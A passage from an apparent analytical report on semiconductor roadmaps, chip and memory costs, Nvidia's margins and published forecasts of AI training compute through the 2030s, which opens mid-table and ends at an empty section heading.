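| A14 | 2028 | nanosheet | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | nanosheet | 42 nm | 98 nm | 1.5 |
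| A7 | 2033 | nanosheet or CFET | 42 nm | 80 nm | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | CFET | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | CFET | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 |

Press accounts disagree about the years. Wccftech gives 2034 for A7 and 2040 for A3. Imec's articles specify which transistor belongs to which node but give no years. In imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, published in September 2026, nanosheets last until A10 and the CFET becomes an option at A7. TSMC's recent pace of about three years per generation supports Wccftech's later dates. At that pace, A10 would arrive in 2031, A7 in 2034 and A3 in 2040.

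With either set of dates, logic density grows 9–10% a year. Under imec's roadmap it would grow 3.2-fold between 2026 and 2038, compared with 64-fold if it doubled every two years, as in Moore's law. The first step is realistic, since imec's cell sizes imply a 1.22-fold gain at A14 and TSMC promises 1.23-fold for logic. The density of a whole chip would grow less, because on-chip memory and analog circuits shrink more slowly than logic.

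In this plan, closer gate spacing contributes a factor of only 1.2 over the whole period, and the spacing stays at 42 nm from A10 to A5. The remaining factor of 2.6 comes from shorter cells, which require new ways to arrange the transistors.

### The CFET

The n-type and p-type transistors in a logic cell need a gap between them. The forksheet, an imec design, narrows this gap by placing an insulating wall in it. According to imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs for adoption in the logic technology*, the forksheet extends the use of nanosheet transistors to the A10 node. The CFET removes the sideways gap by stacking one type on top of the other. According to Always Be Curious, Intel's experiments with CFETs reduced the area of logic circuits by 30–50%, which would make them 1.4 to 2 times as dense.

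Manufacturers could build a CFET in two ways. In the monolithic version, they deposit all the layers first and then carve out both transistors together, which requires cutting and filling very deep, narrow structures. In the sequential version, they pattern the lower and upper transistors separately. Each step is easier, but they have to flip the wafer twice, which distorts it and makes the layers hard to align. Imec expects the monolithic version to reach factories sooner.

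The lower transistor is harder to connect because the upper one is in the way, so Imec reaches it from the back of the wafer. In results from 2026, a new method cut the connection's electrical resistance by almost four-fifths and raised the current through the lower transistors fivefold. The share of lower transistors that survived the process rose from 45% to 85%. That is rapid progress, but a product needs a far higher share. If each transistor had an 85% chance of working, only about one in 11 million circuits with 100 such transistors would work, and an H100 has 80 billion transistors.

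Heat is another problem, because some standard manufacturing steps are hot enough to damage parts of the stack already in place. One such step sets the voltage at which a transistor switches on. Imec tested a lower-temperature version on a CFET structure, where it shifted that voltage by about 30 millivolts, but the test covered only the upper n-type transistors.

Even a working CFET would mainly add density. Imec simulated a ring oscillator, a loop of 15 simple logic gates that engineers use to compare speeds. With CFETs at A7, it ran about as fast as with N2 nanosheets, but only after imec reduced unwanted capacitance around the gates. Keeping the same speed at A5 requires adding the forksheet's wall. At A3, it also requires different silicon crystal orientations for the two types of transistor, which can raise the current by up to 20%.

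The cells in imec's plan shrink by a factor of 1.7 between A7 and A3. If speed stayed the same, heat per unit area would rise by that factor unless each switch used less energy, so imec is trying to limit power density as well as area.

The CFET has not yet been shown to be an improvement, and manufacturers have not committed to it for A7. Imec describes two alternatives for that node. One is to push nanosheets to their limit. The other, which imec calls CMOS 2.0, is to divide a chip into layers, make each with the most suitable process and stack them. Imec acknowledges that chipmakers are reluctant to adopt a new transistor because it requires large investments in equipment. They would want confidence that the CFET would last for several generations before paying for it.

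If the CFET succeeds, logic will be roughly twice as dense by the end of the 2030s as it would be otherwise. Logic would be 1.5 times as dense as at N2 if progress ends with A10, 1.9 times with a last generation of nanosheets at A7, and 3.2 times with CFETs at A3.

### Two-dimensional materials

After A3, imec plans to replace the silicon in the channel with two-dimensional materials, such as molybdenum disulfide. At the A2 node, which Always Be Curious dates to around 2041, channels would be less than 10 nm long. Controlling the current in such short channels requires very thin sheets, but the current falls sharply in thin silicon. Two-dimensional materials form layers only about 0.7 nm thick and should still conduct well.

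These transistors would be a new kind of device, and imec itself says breakthroughs are still needed. Growing good layers normally takes about 1,000 °C, hot enough to ruin the rest of the chip, so imec grows them on another surface and then transfers them. Imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* reports that one such transfer left more than 99.5% of the layer intact on a full-sized wafer. Other problems are further from a solution. Engineers cannot yet reliably adjust the material's conductivity by adding other atoms, as they do with silicon, because changing even one atom disturbs such a thin layer. They also have no single material that works well for both types of transistor.

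Imec wants to gain experience with two-dimensional materials in less demanding parts first. From the A7 node, simple transistors made of these materials could switch power on and off from the back of the wafer. The logic would still be silicon, so two-dimensional materials are unlikely to affect computing speed much before 2040.

### Larger packages

Manufacturers have much more ambitious plans for packaging. TSMC measures its packages in reticles of 858 square millimetres. It currently makes packages of 5.5 reticles, about 4,700 square millimetres. In 2028 it plans to make 14-reticle packages, with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of high-bandwidth memory. In 2029 it plans to make even larger packages and a 40-reticle system that would cover about half a wafer.

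A package with more dies is faster, but the dies come from the same supply of wafers. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 60 whole dies of the largest size, enough for 30 packages of two dies or six packages of ten. A ten-die package is five times as fast as a two-die package, but the total computing power from the wafer is the same.

Nvidia's yearly releases can make silicon seem to improve faster than it does. In March 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin for 2026, Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028. Rubin Ultra was to be twice as fast as Rubin because it would have four large compute dies instead of two. Adding dies lets a developer use fewer, more powerful processors, but it does little to reduce the money or wafers needed for a given amount of compute.

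Packaging can raise the output of a wafer indirectly by letting designers combine several smaller dies instead of using one large one. If a wafer has one random defect per ten square centimetres, a simple model predicts that 42% of the largest dies will be free of defects, compared with 81% of dies a quarter of that size. Designers already save many faulty dies by switching off the damaged parts, so the real gain is smaller, and it comes only once.

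Stacking can also save expensive silicon. In the typical chip that TSMC uses for its density figures, half the area is memory and analog circuits. Moving these to a separate die made with an older process would leave twice as much room for logic on the most advanced wafers. AMD's MI455X already does this in part. TSMC plans to let customers stack one A14 die on another from 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections per unit area as in an N2 stack. But such a stack uses twice as much A14 silicon as a single die and is harder to cool.

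### Memory and optical links

The larger packages could make the memory gap worse. A Rubin has eight memory stacks for two compute dies, or four per die. TSMC's 14-reticle package has room for only about two per die. If its dies are about as fast as Rubin's, each stack would have to deliver data twice as fast to keep the present balance between memory and compute.

HBM4, the generation of stacked memory that Rubin uses, has twice as many data connections per stack as the previous one. Nvidia gives Rubin's memory bandwidth as 22 trillion bytes per second, 2.75 times that of the B200. But Rubin's 8-bit computing speed is 3.9 times the B200's, so it does more operations for each byte it can fetch. Nvidia plans another new generation of memory for Feynman.

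Imec's longer-term answer is to put memory in the interposer, the slice of silicon that connects the dies in a package. Today's interposers mostly carry signals. By A2, imec wants them to hold 300 megabits of memory per square millimetre, compared with about 40 now, and to provide 200 times as much bandwidth per unit area as at A14. Reaching those targets by 2041 would require capacity to grow 14% a year and bandwidth 50% a year. These are research targets, so they are weak evidence of what manufacturers will be able to sell.

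Optical links have a firmer date. Data centres already send data between racks as light, but the parts that convert electrical signals into light usually sit in plug-in modules at the edge of a circuit board. TSMC planned to start producing a version in 2026 that sits inside the chip package. It expects this version to use half the power of a plug-in module, with a tenth of the delay. If links used a tenth of a cluster's power, this would save 5% of the total.

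### How accurate past roadmaps were

Imec's earlier roadmaps show how much its dates can change. The dates in the 2022 roadmap come from Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036*, and those in the 2025 roadmap come from a summary on SemiWiki.

| Date of roadmap | A7 | First CFET | A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2030 | 2032 | 2036 |
| 2023 | 2030 | unclear | 2036 |
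| 2025 | 2031 | 2031 | n/a |
| 2026 | 2033–34 | 2033–34 | 2041 |

Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* puts the CFET at the A10 node in 2028 in one place and at the A5 node in another, so its position on the 2023 roadmap is unclear.

Over four years, the expected date for A7 slipped by three or four years, so the node is hardly closer than it was in 2022. The CFET slipped by only one or two years because imec now expects it at an earlier node. The planned pace has also slowed. In 2022, Luc Van den hove, then imec's chief executive, predicted eight to ten more generations, one every two to two and a half years (Singer, 2022). Imec repeated that pace in 2023, but the latest roadmap averages 2.6 years between nodes.

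In 2022, A7 was planned for 2030. It now looks likely to arrive in 2033 or 2034, making the wait from 2022 about 1.4 times as long as planned. The wait for A2 has grown by a similar factor. If the time remaining until the current dates also grows by this factor, A7 will arrive around 2037 and A3 around 2043, and logic density will grow about 7% a year instead of 9–10%. This correction is rough, and the delays could be longer because none of these nodes has arrived yet.

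Manufacturers' plans for the next few years have been more reliable. TSMC has not changed the date for A14 since announcing it in April 2025. A16 slipped from 2026 to 2027, although Zhang said that the process would be ready in 2026 and that the timing depended on customers. Intel planned to introduce backside power with its 20A process in 2024, but cancelled 20A and introduced the technology a year later with 18A.

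A delay to one technology does not always slow progress, because manufacturers may have an alternative. In 2023 imec expected High-NA EUV lithography to be in volume production in 2025 or 2026, but TSMC now plans to start in 2030. TSMC waited partly because its engineers found ways to keep shrinking circuits with the machines they had.

Roadmaps can also be right about a process but wrong about its benefits, as happened with the 45 nm processors that never reached 10 GHz. Similarly, manufacturers might deliver the density planned for the CFET but find that heat prevents chips from using it fully. Such an error would affect forecasts of computing power more than a delay of a year or two.

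### Whether progress is stalling

Chipmakers and imec argue that transistor size has become a poor measure of progress. In 2022, Van den hove described his 20-year roadmap as more aggressive than what the industry had achieved in previous decades. The industry association SEMI (2026) expects the next leap to come from combining logic, memory, optics, packaging and software, according to its introduction to an interview with Van den hove's successor, Patrick Vandenameele. On this view, buyers of AI systems care about the work a whole system does, and designers still have many ways to improve that.

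Sceptics point out that a full process generation used to roughly double density, whereas A14 adds 20%. Tom's Hardware describes the constant gate spacing from A10 to A5 as almost an admission that "classical transistor scaling is running out of steam", but the article concludes that Moore's law continues through smaller cells. PC Gamer considers rising costs the strongest argument that Moore's law has ended, because Moore's original observation was partly about cost.

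The two sides mostly agree on the technical figures but disagree about which gains to count. For training compute, which gains matter depends on what the developer lacks. Larger packages and better links help a developer whose chips spend much of their time waiting for data. They help much less when the developer has run out of money or wafers, because most of the extra speed comes from extra silicon. The sceptics' measure is the better guide in that case.

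Even at 7–10% a year, logic density would grow by a factor of 2 to 2.6 over a decade. Performance per dollar would have to grow six- to ninefold in that time to maintain its current growth of 20–25% a year, which excludes gains from shorter number formats. Under present plans, manufacturing can supply part of that increase, and the rest would have to come from better circuit design, more efficient use of memory and lower prices.

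## What each further improvement costs

Denser transistors make computing cheaper only if the price of a wafer rises more slowly than the number of working transistors on it. According to the economist Kenneth Flamm, each new generation of manufacturing since the mid-1960s shrank the smallest features by 30%, which halved the area of a circuit, and the cost of making a transistor fell 20–30% a year on average. On the newest processes, that cost has roughly stopped falling and may be rising. But the silicon in an AI chip accounts for only about 3% of what the buyer pays, so memory prices and the seller's margin can affect the price more.

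### Cost per transistor

If a new process fits 1.2 times as many transistors on a wafer and the wafer costs *x*% more, the cost per transistor changes by a factor of

(1 + *x*/100) / 1.2

TSMC promises that its A14 manufacturing process will be 1.2 times as dense as its N2 process. An N2 wafer reportedly costs about $30,000, so A14 will make transistors cheaper only if its wafers cost less than $36,000. That assumes the same share of dies work on both. If 60% of dies worked on N2 but only 55% on A14, an A14 wafer would have to cost less than about $33,000.

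TSMC does not publish its prices, and press reports conflict. TechNode (2025) and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* give the same price for N2 but different prices for N3. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* reports that N2 is 15% denser than N3.

| Change of process | Density | Reported wafer price | Change in cost per transistor |
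|---|---|---|---|
| N3 to N2 (TechNode) | 1.15× | $25,000–27,000 to $30,000 | −3% to +4% |
| N3 to N2 (Tom's Hardware) | 1.15× | $18,000–20,000 to $30,000 | +30% to +45% |
| N2 to A16 (Tom's Hardware) | 1.07–1.10× | $30,000 to $45,000 | +36% to +40% |

The lower N3 price dates from 2022, and TSMC may have raised it since. *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (TrendForce, 2025) reports that prices for TSMC's 3 to 7 nm processes would also rise by a few percent in 2026. TechNode's figures are therefore the better guide for a customer choosing between N3 and N2 now, and they put the cost per transistor at about the same on both. The A16 price is a rumour.

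In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, Bajarin (2026) estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI die cost about $5.40 to make at N5 and will cost about $11 at A16. He is more confident that the cost is rising than he is about the exact figures.

There is also older evidence that transistor costs stopped falling. Google's Milind Shah said at a conference in 2023 that the cost of a transistor had been flat since the 28 nm generation. Or-Bach, who reported the remark, had made the same claim in 2014, but he runs a company that promotes stacked chips as an alternative to shrinking transistors. There is some reason to doubt earlier graphs of rising costs, too. Greg Yeric of ARM traced them all to one consulting firm's model in a talk, according to a blog post by Cadence, which makes chip-design software.

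Silicon would still make some progress if transistors stopped getting cheaper. A chip moved from N2 to A14 at the same area and power runs about 1.26 times as fast, so wafers could cost up to 26% more before the silicon cost per operation rose.

### Factories and lithography machines

Wafer prices are rising partly because factories cost more. Bajarin estimates that building capacity for 50,000 wafers a month required $16 billion of capital at N5 and requires $28–30 billion at N2 and A16. A factory of that size processes 3 million wafers in five years, so the capital cost per wafer over that period rises from about $5,300 to between $9,300 and $10,000. That would account for about 30% of the increase in wafer price from $16,000 at N5 to $30,000 at N2.

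Each further improvement costs more partly because factories can reuse less of their old equipment. At the last major transition they kept 60–70% of it, but nanosheet transistors and backside power delivery need many new machines.

High-NA EUV machines, the best-known example of an expensive tool, cost $300–400 million each, according to *Google Data Indicates Transistor Costs Are Expected to Increase*. If a $350 million machine handles 100 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time for five years, it makes about 3.5 million passes, so each pass costs about $100. Printing 20 layers this way would add about $2,000 to the cost of a wafer, not counting masks, materials and staff. That is about 7% of the price of a $30,000 wafer, but a very small share of the price of the AI chips cut from it.

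The larger risk is that customers stop paying for new manufacturing processes. Bajarin argues that without AI, rising costs might have forced a pause or a drastic slowdown at the leading edge, because few other products earn enough to justify the expense. If he is right, a fall in AI spending would slow the growth of training compute both by reducing the number of chips developers buy and by delaying better ones.

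### The seller's margin

Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to make, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. Of that, $2,900 goes to high-bandwidth memory and $1,100 to advanced packaging, while the two logic dies make up less than 15% of the total. Epoch AI estimates that a wafer costs $17,000 and that 60% is the most likely share of working dies. With about 60 dies per wafer, each working die costs roughly $470, or $940 for the pair. The rest of the $6,400 covers power delivery, testing, and dies and memory lost when packaging fails.

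Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's gross margin on the chip at about 80%, which implies a price of $32,000. That is within the $30,000–40,000 range Jensen Huang gave for a Blackwell GPU, according to Tom's Hardware. If each wafer cost $45,000 instead of $17,000, the silicon in each chip would cost about $1,560 more. The price would rise by 5% if Nvidia added only that amount, but by 24% if it kept its margin at 80%.

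Nvidia's company-wide margin was lower, at 72.7% in its 2024 financial year (Lockwood, 2026, *GTC 2026 recap*). Epoch AI notes that most Blackwell chips are sold inside larger systems, probably at lower margins. The production cost also leaves out research and software, so not all of the 80% is profit.

Google and Amazon pay only the production cost plus a manufacturing partner's margin for the chips they design themselves. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025, Amazon's Trainium2 gave 1.9 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, and Google's TPU v6e gave 2.5 times as much. If all three chips cost about the same to make per unit of performance, roughly half to three-fifths of Nvidia's price is margin that Google and Amazon avoid.

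The production costs suggest a similar figure. A supplier with a 50% margin would sell the B200 for $12,800, and $32,000 is 2.5 times that. The comparison with in-house chips is less reliable because it also reflects differences in design and number format. Counting the GB300 at its 8-bit speed would widen the gap to between 2.9 and 3.9 times, and margins are unlikely to explain all of that.

A fall in margins could therefore raise the price-performance of Nvidia's chips by a factor of 2 to 2.5, a one-time gain equal to three to five years of improvement at 20–25% a year. Chips make up only about half the cost of a training run, so a developer would get 1.3 to 1.4 times as much compute for its money if the other costs stayed the same.

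Some developers already get part of this gain. Lockwood noted that in March 2026 none of the three leading AI models depended exclusively on Nvidia's chips. Google and its partner Broadcom have also begun selling TPUs to other companies, which should put pressure on Nvidia's prices. But a developer that rents chips from Google or Amazon pays their margin instead of Nvidia's.

### Separating engineering from pricing

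Profit margins also affect how fast chips seem to improve. Performance per dollar of price equals performance per dollar of production cost multiplied by the share of the price that covers production. When margins fall, that share rises, which looks like technical progress in price data even though the chip is no better.

The step from the H100 to the B200 is a rough example. In 2024, SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* put the H100's gross margin above 85%. At that margin, an H100 sold for $30,000 cost less than $4,500 to make.

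| | H100 | B200 | Change in performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 2,000 trillion | 4,500 trillion | n/a |
| Production cost | $4,500 | $6,400 | 1.6× |
| Price | $30,000 | $32,000 | 2.1× |

On a logarithmic scale, about 60% of the improvement in price-performance for buyers came from better engineering and cheaper production, and 40% came from a lower seller's margin. The split is approximate because the two margin figures come from different sources, but it suggests that the recent jump in price-performance overstates how fast the technology improved.

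Margins can also rise. Lockwood argues that Nvidia sets prices according to what a chip can earn for its buyer. He infers from Nvidia's revenue projections that Rubin chips might cost almost five times as much per watt as Blackwell chips. His estimate is speculative, but if a better chip earns its owner more, a dominant seller can keep much of the gain. Price-performance would then improve more slowly than the engineering alone would allow.

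### The 2026 memory shortage

Memory prices are pushing up the cost of computing. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, worldwide revenue from DRAM, the type of memory that HBM is made from, was 369% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Shipments grew only about 4%, so the average price rose about 4.5-fold. DRAM that once cost 20–30 cents per gigabit now costs about $2.

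HBM was already the largest part of an AI chip's cost. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, mostly before the steepest price rises. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. At those prices, the 288 gigabytes (2,304 gigabits) of HBM4 in Nvidia's Rubin would cost $6,900 to $12,700, more than it cost to make an entire B200.

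The effect on buyers again depends on Nvidia's margin. Epoch AI estimates that the B200's 192 gigabytes of memory cost about $1.90 per gigabit. At $4 per gigabit, they would cost about $3,300 more. If Nvidia passed on only that amount, the price would rise by 10%. If it kept its 80% margin, the price would rise by half, which would undo about two years of improvement at 20–25% a year.

Memory also takes money away from the rest of a data centre. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecasts that the large cloud companies' capital spending will grow 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, and that the share spent on memory and flash storage will rise from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. Those figures imply that spending on everything else will fall about 9% in 2027, even though total spending rises. The companies' own statements suggest a smaller effect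 so far. Epoch AI reports that Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of a $190 billion spending plan to higher component prices.

The memory shortage probably won't end soon. Han (2026), in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*, reports that AI and cloud companies are signing supply contracts for three to five years. In July, Han's *HBM prices set to double in 2027* gave rising production costs as another reason for higher HBM prices. TrendForce expects increases in ordinary DRAM prices to slow to 0–5% a quarter by late 2027, but it doesn't expect prices to fall by then.

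Over a decade, though, the shortage is more likely to be a temporary setback than a new trend. Memory prices have boomed before. Server memory peaked at about $1 per gigabit in 2018 and later became much cheaper as supply caught up. A forecast for the early 2030s could therefore be too pessimistic if it starts from 2026 prices. For the next two or three years, 2025 prices may be too low a starting point.

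### Research is getting less productive

Better chips also take more and more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much effort it took to sustain Moore's law. They used a simple equation:

growth rate of transistors per chip = effective number of researchers × research productivity

Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35% a year, while the effective number of researchers (research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker) rose more than 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by the same factor. The OECD points out that the effective number of researchers is not a headcount, because the spending also pays for equipment and materials.

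An 18-fold rise in research effort over 43 years is about 7% a year, so keeping up the same pace of progress would mean doubling the effort every decade. The industry no longer keeps up that pace of progress, and Imec's roadmap projects logic density growing only 9–10% a year.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that Bloom and colleagues' result depends on how one defines an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold. This is a fair criticism of the claim that ideas are harder to find, but it makes little difference to a forecast of chip progress, because developers want performance to keep growing by a certain percentage, and Bloom and colleagues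 measure how much research that takes.

The 18-fold figure is less certain. Bloom and colleagues also made a narrower estimate that left out research unrelated to semiconductors, and it gave an eightfold rise. Guzey and colleagues show that further assumptions could eliminate the rise, for example that half of semiconductor research now concerns other products, such as solar cells, and that the average researcher is less talented than in the 1970s. They offer this only to test how robust the result is, and they find it implausible that the effort needed stayed constant. Nintil, a research blog, defends the narrower conclusion that the United States spends more on research for the same yearly progress. Even the eightfold figure means that effort must double about every 14 years.

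*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) found that companies produce more patents per unit of research than they used to, but grow less for a given number of patents. The data cover firms in general, but if the same holds for chipmakers, their researchers may be as inventive as ever while each invention improves a chip by less.

### Time, production or research

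A forecast also has to assume something about why chips improve. The simplest assumption is that costs fall at a constant rate over time, as in a generalised Moore's law:

cost = *b* × e^(−*mt*)

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, proposed that cost depends on experience instead. Under Wright's law,

cost = *a* × *Q*^(−*w*)

where *Q* is cumulative production, so each doubling of *Q* cuts the cost by the same percentage. If *Q* grows exponentially at a rate *g*, the cost falls at a constant rate *w* × *g*, and the two laws make identical predictions. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) uses this to explain why both fit so many products.

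Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production growth changes. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) includes 19 years of data on hard disks. Costs fell about 45% a year while cumulative production grew about 84% a year. The exponent in Wright's law, *w*, was 0.91, so each doubling of cumulative production cut the cost by 47%. If the growth rate of production had halved, Wright's law would predict that costs fell only about 24% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 45%.

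*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such laws on 62 technologies by using earlier data to predict later costs. Wright's law was the most accurate, but only slightly more so than Moore's, as *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) notes. The test also slightly favours Wright's law, because it uses the actual level of later production, which a real forecaster would not know.

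Predicting costs accurately from production does not show that production causes them to fall. Lower prices increase demand, so part of the correlation comes from lower costs leading to more production. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) explains that a model with production as its only factor attributes savings from research to production. A two-factor model adds research spending, but when production and research spending grow together, their effects are hard to separate.

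The Second World War provided a better test of whether producing more lowers costs, because governments ordered weapons for military reasons, not because they had become cheaper. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) found that production experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to falling costs. Aircraft and ships differ greatly from chips, but this is the clearest evidence on cause and effect.

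Whether chips improve with time or with cumulative production matters for the 2030s because AI chip production is unlikely to keep growing as fast as it has. Suppose chips improve 20–25% a year now and the growth rate of cumulative production halves. Improvement would stay at 20–25% a year if it depends only on time, fall to 10–12% if it depends only on production, and fall to 15–18% if it depends equally on both.

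### AI in chip design

Chip companies have used AI in design for several years, with modest gains in the chips and larger savings in labour. Google's AlphaChip decides where to place the blocks of a chip. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaChip had placed 25 blocks of the TPU v6e, with wires 6.2% shorter than in layouts by human experts. If wires use half of a chip's energy and all of them became that much shorter, the chip would use about 3% less energy. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found in 2023 that older methods often matched or beat AlphaChip, though Google replied that the researchers had not trained it properly.

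Nvidia has used reinforcement learning to design adders, the circuits that add binary numbers. In 2022 it reported that one of these adders was 25% smaller than an equally fast one from standard design software, and that the H100 contains nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits. The same year, Dally said that converting Nvidia's library of standard cells to a new process used to take about ten people most of a year, but that an AI tool could do most of the work in a few days on a couple of GPUs.

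Language models have extended this work to new tasks. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses them to write and improve code, found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and Google included the simpler version in an upcoming TPU. AlphaEvolve also made an important piece of Gemini's training software 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. In early 2026 the start-up Verkor reported that an AI agent had designed a complete, simple processor in 12 hours from a 219-word specification. The processor was about as fast as a cheap laptop chip from 2011. The design used an academic model of a 7 nm process, so no factory could make it without changes.

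None of these results comes close to the gains from tensor cores or shorter number formats. The case for expecting more rests on how much research AI could do. If progress requires research effort to double every 10 to 14 years, AI systems that doubled the output of the existing researchers would provide the increase needed for about a decade. That seems achievable, because much of the work is writing code, running simulations and checking designs.

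The main objection is that much of chip research is physical. A test wafer spends months in a factory, on equipment that someone has to pay for. More ideas do not help much if the factory cannot test them. If half the time in a research project goes to experiments that AI cannot speed up, making everything else instant would only double the pace. AI could still help by choosing better experiments or replacing some with simulations, but a simulation of a new material can be no more accurate than the measurements it is based on.

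Even if AI eliminated all the research time before construction, building a factory and bringing it to full output would still take three to five years. This delays the benefits more than it limits the eventual pace of progress, because manufacturers develop several processes at once. New circuit designs can reach customers much sooner because existing factories can make them. AI is therefore likely to improve circuits and software first, and to have little effect on manufacturing before the early 2030s.

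## How published forecasts treat chip improvement

Most published forecasts of AI compute assume that chips improve by 28–40% a year, and most take that rate from Epoch AI's historical data. Their agreement is therefore little evidence that the rate will last. They differ much more on spending, electricity and factory capacity, and few extend past 2030.

### Early forecasts

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drafted a report on when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. Her model multiplied spending by operations per dollar and adjusted for better algorithms. She assumed that operations per dollar would double every 2.5 years, or grow 32% a year, and level off after rising about a millionfold. That takes 20 doublings, or 50 years at a constant pace, so the ceiling hardly affects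 her forecast for the 2030s. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

The ceiling may be too high. In Ho and colleagues' energy model, even if chips were free and reached the central estimate of the efficiency limit, they would perform only about 2,300 times as many operations per dollar as an H100, unless electricity became cheaper.

Cotra also assumed that the cost of the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. On those assumptions, better chips account for 44% of the growth in compute after 2025. The actual share from better chips since 2020 has been a fifth to a quarter, because training costs have grown 3.5× a year.

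In 2022, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, was more pessimistic about spending. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as the leading model of 2012, growth of about 5.3× a year. CSET argued that training cost too much and AI chips were too scarce for compute to keep growing so fast, and that a slowdown might already have begun. Growth since 2020 has been almost as fast, so later warnings that money is about to run out deserve some caution.

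### Forecasts to 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) estimates the largest training run that various constraints would allow by the end of the decade.

| Constraint | Largest possible run in 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip supply | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
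| Delays in communication between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible, and that electricity supply would be the first limit on training runs and chip supply the second.

Better chips matter a great deal in this estimate because they reduce the power a training run needs. The calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 Meta model, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s drawing up to 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become 1.28 times as energy-efficient each year, or about four times as efficient by 2030. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would double efficiency again, and runs would last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so power rises only about 200-fold,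 to roughly 6 gigawatts.

Without the fourfold gain in efficiency, the same run would need about 22 gigawatts. Without that gain or 8-bit arithmetic, it would need 45 gigawatts, the most that Epoch AI thought one developer could gather across the United States. Epoch AI's central estimate for one developer was 8 gigawatts, which would allow a run of only about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP without either improvement.

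Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, extends the existing 4–5× annual growth in training compute to a run of about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. The cluster would cost around $200 billion, and the run would need about 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI assumes that performance per dollar grows 1.3× a year. It acknowledges that chip progress could slow, as it did when Dennard scaling ended, but saw no sign of this in 2025. It also cites Ho and colleagues' lower estimate of how much further efficiency can improve, which is 50-fold.

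These assumptions are not quite consistent. The report forecasts that training costs will grow 2–3× a year, and multiplying that by 1.3 gives only 2.6–3.9×. Shorter number formats could make up the difference, since the 1.3× trend appears to leave them out. If so, the forecast depends on gains from shorter formats, which are running out.

Chip supply could also slow growth before 2030. *AI in 2030* puts growth in the world's installed AI computing power at 2.3× a year, much slower than growth in training compute. A frontier run used about 2.5% of that computing power in 2025, so developers could still use a larger share. If run length stays constant and training compute grows 4–5× a year, the share would reach 40% in three and a half to five years. Epoch AI's 2024 study treated 40% as the most that one company could obtain. Once a run reached that limit, training compute could grow no faster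 than the total supply.

Limits on the length of training runs lead to a similar date. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* compares the growth of training compute, 4.8× a year, with the growth of the compute that the largest systems could supply in a one-year run, 3.2× a year. It projects that training compute will reach this one-year maximum in March 2029, with a 90% interval from February 2028 to November 2030, and that growth would then fall to 3.2× a year.

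The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert panel's assessment for governments, concludes that problems with chip production are significant but unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates until 2030, "if investment is sustained". It reports that chip production could support a training run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030, ten times what the trend requires. The report appears to draw on the same 2024 study, so it does not independently support Epoch AI's forecast. The panel also lists chip manufacturing, energy and capital among the constraints for which evidence is limited.

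### Forecasts of chip supply

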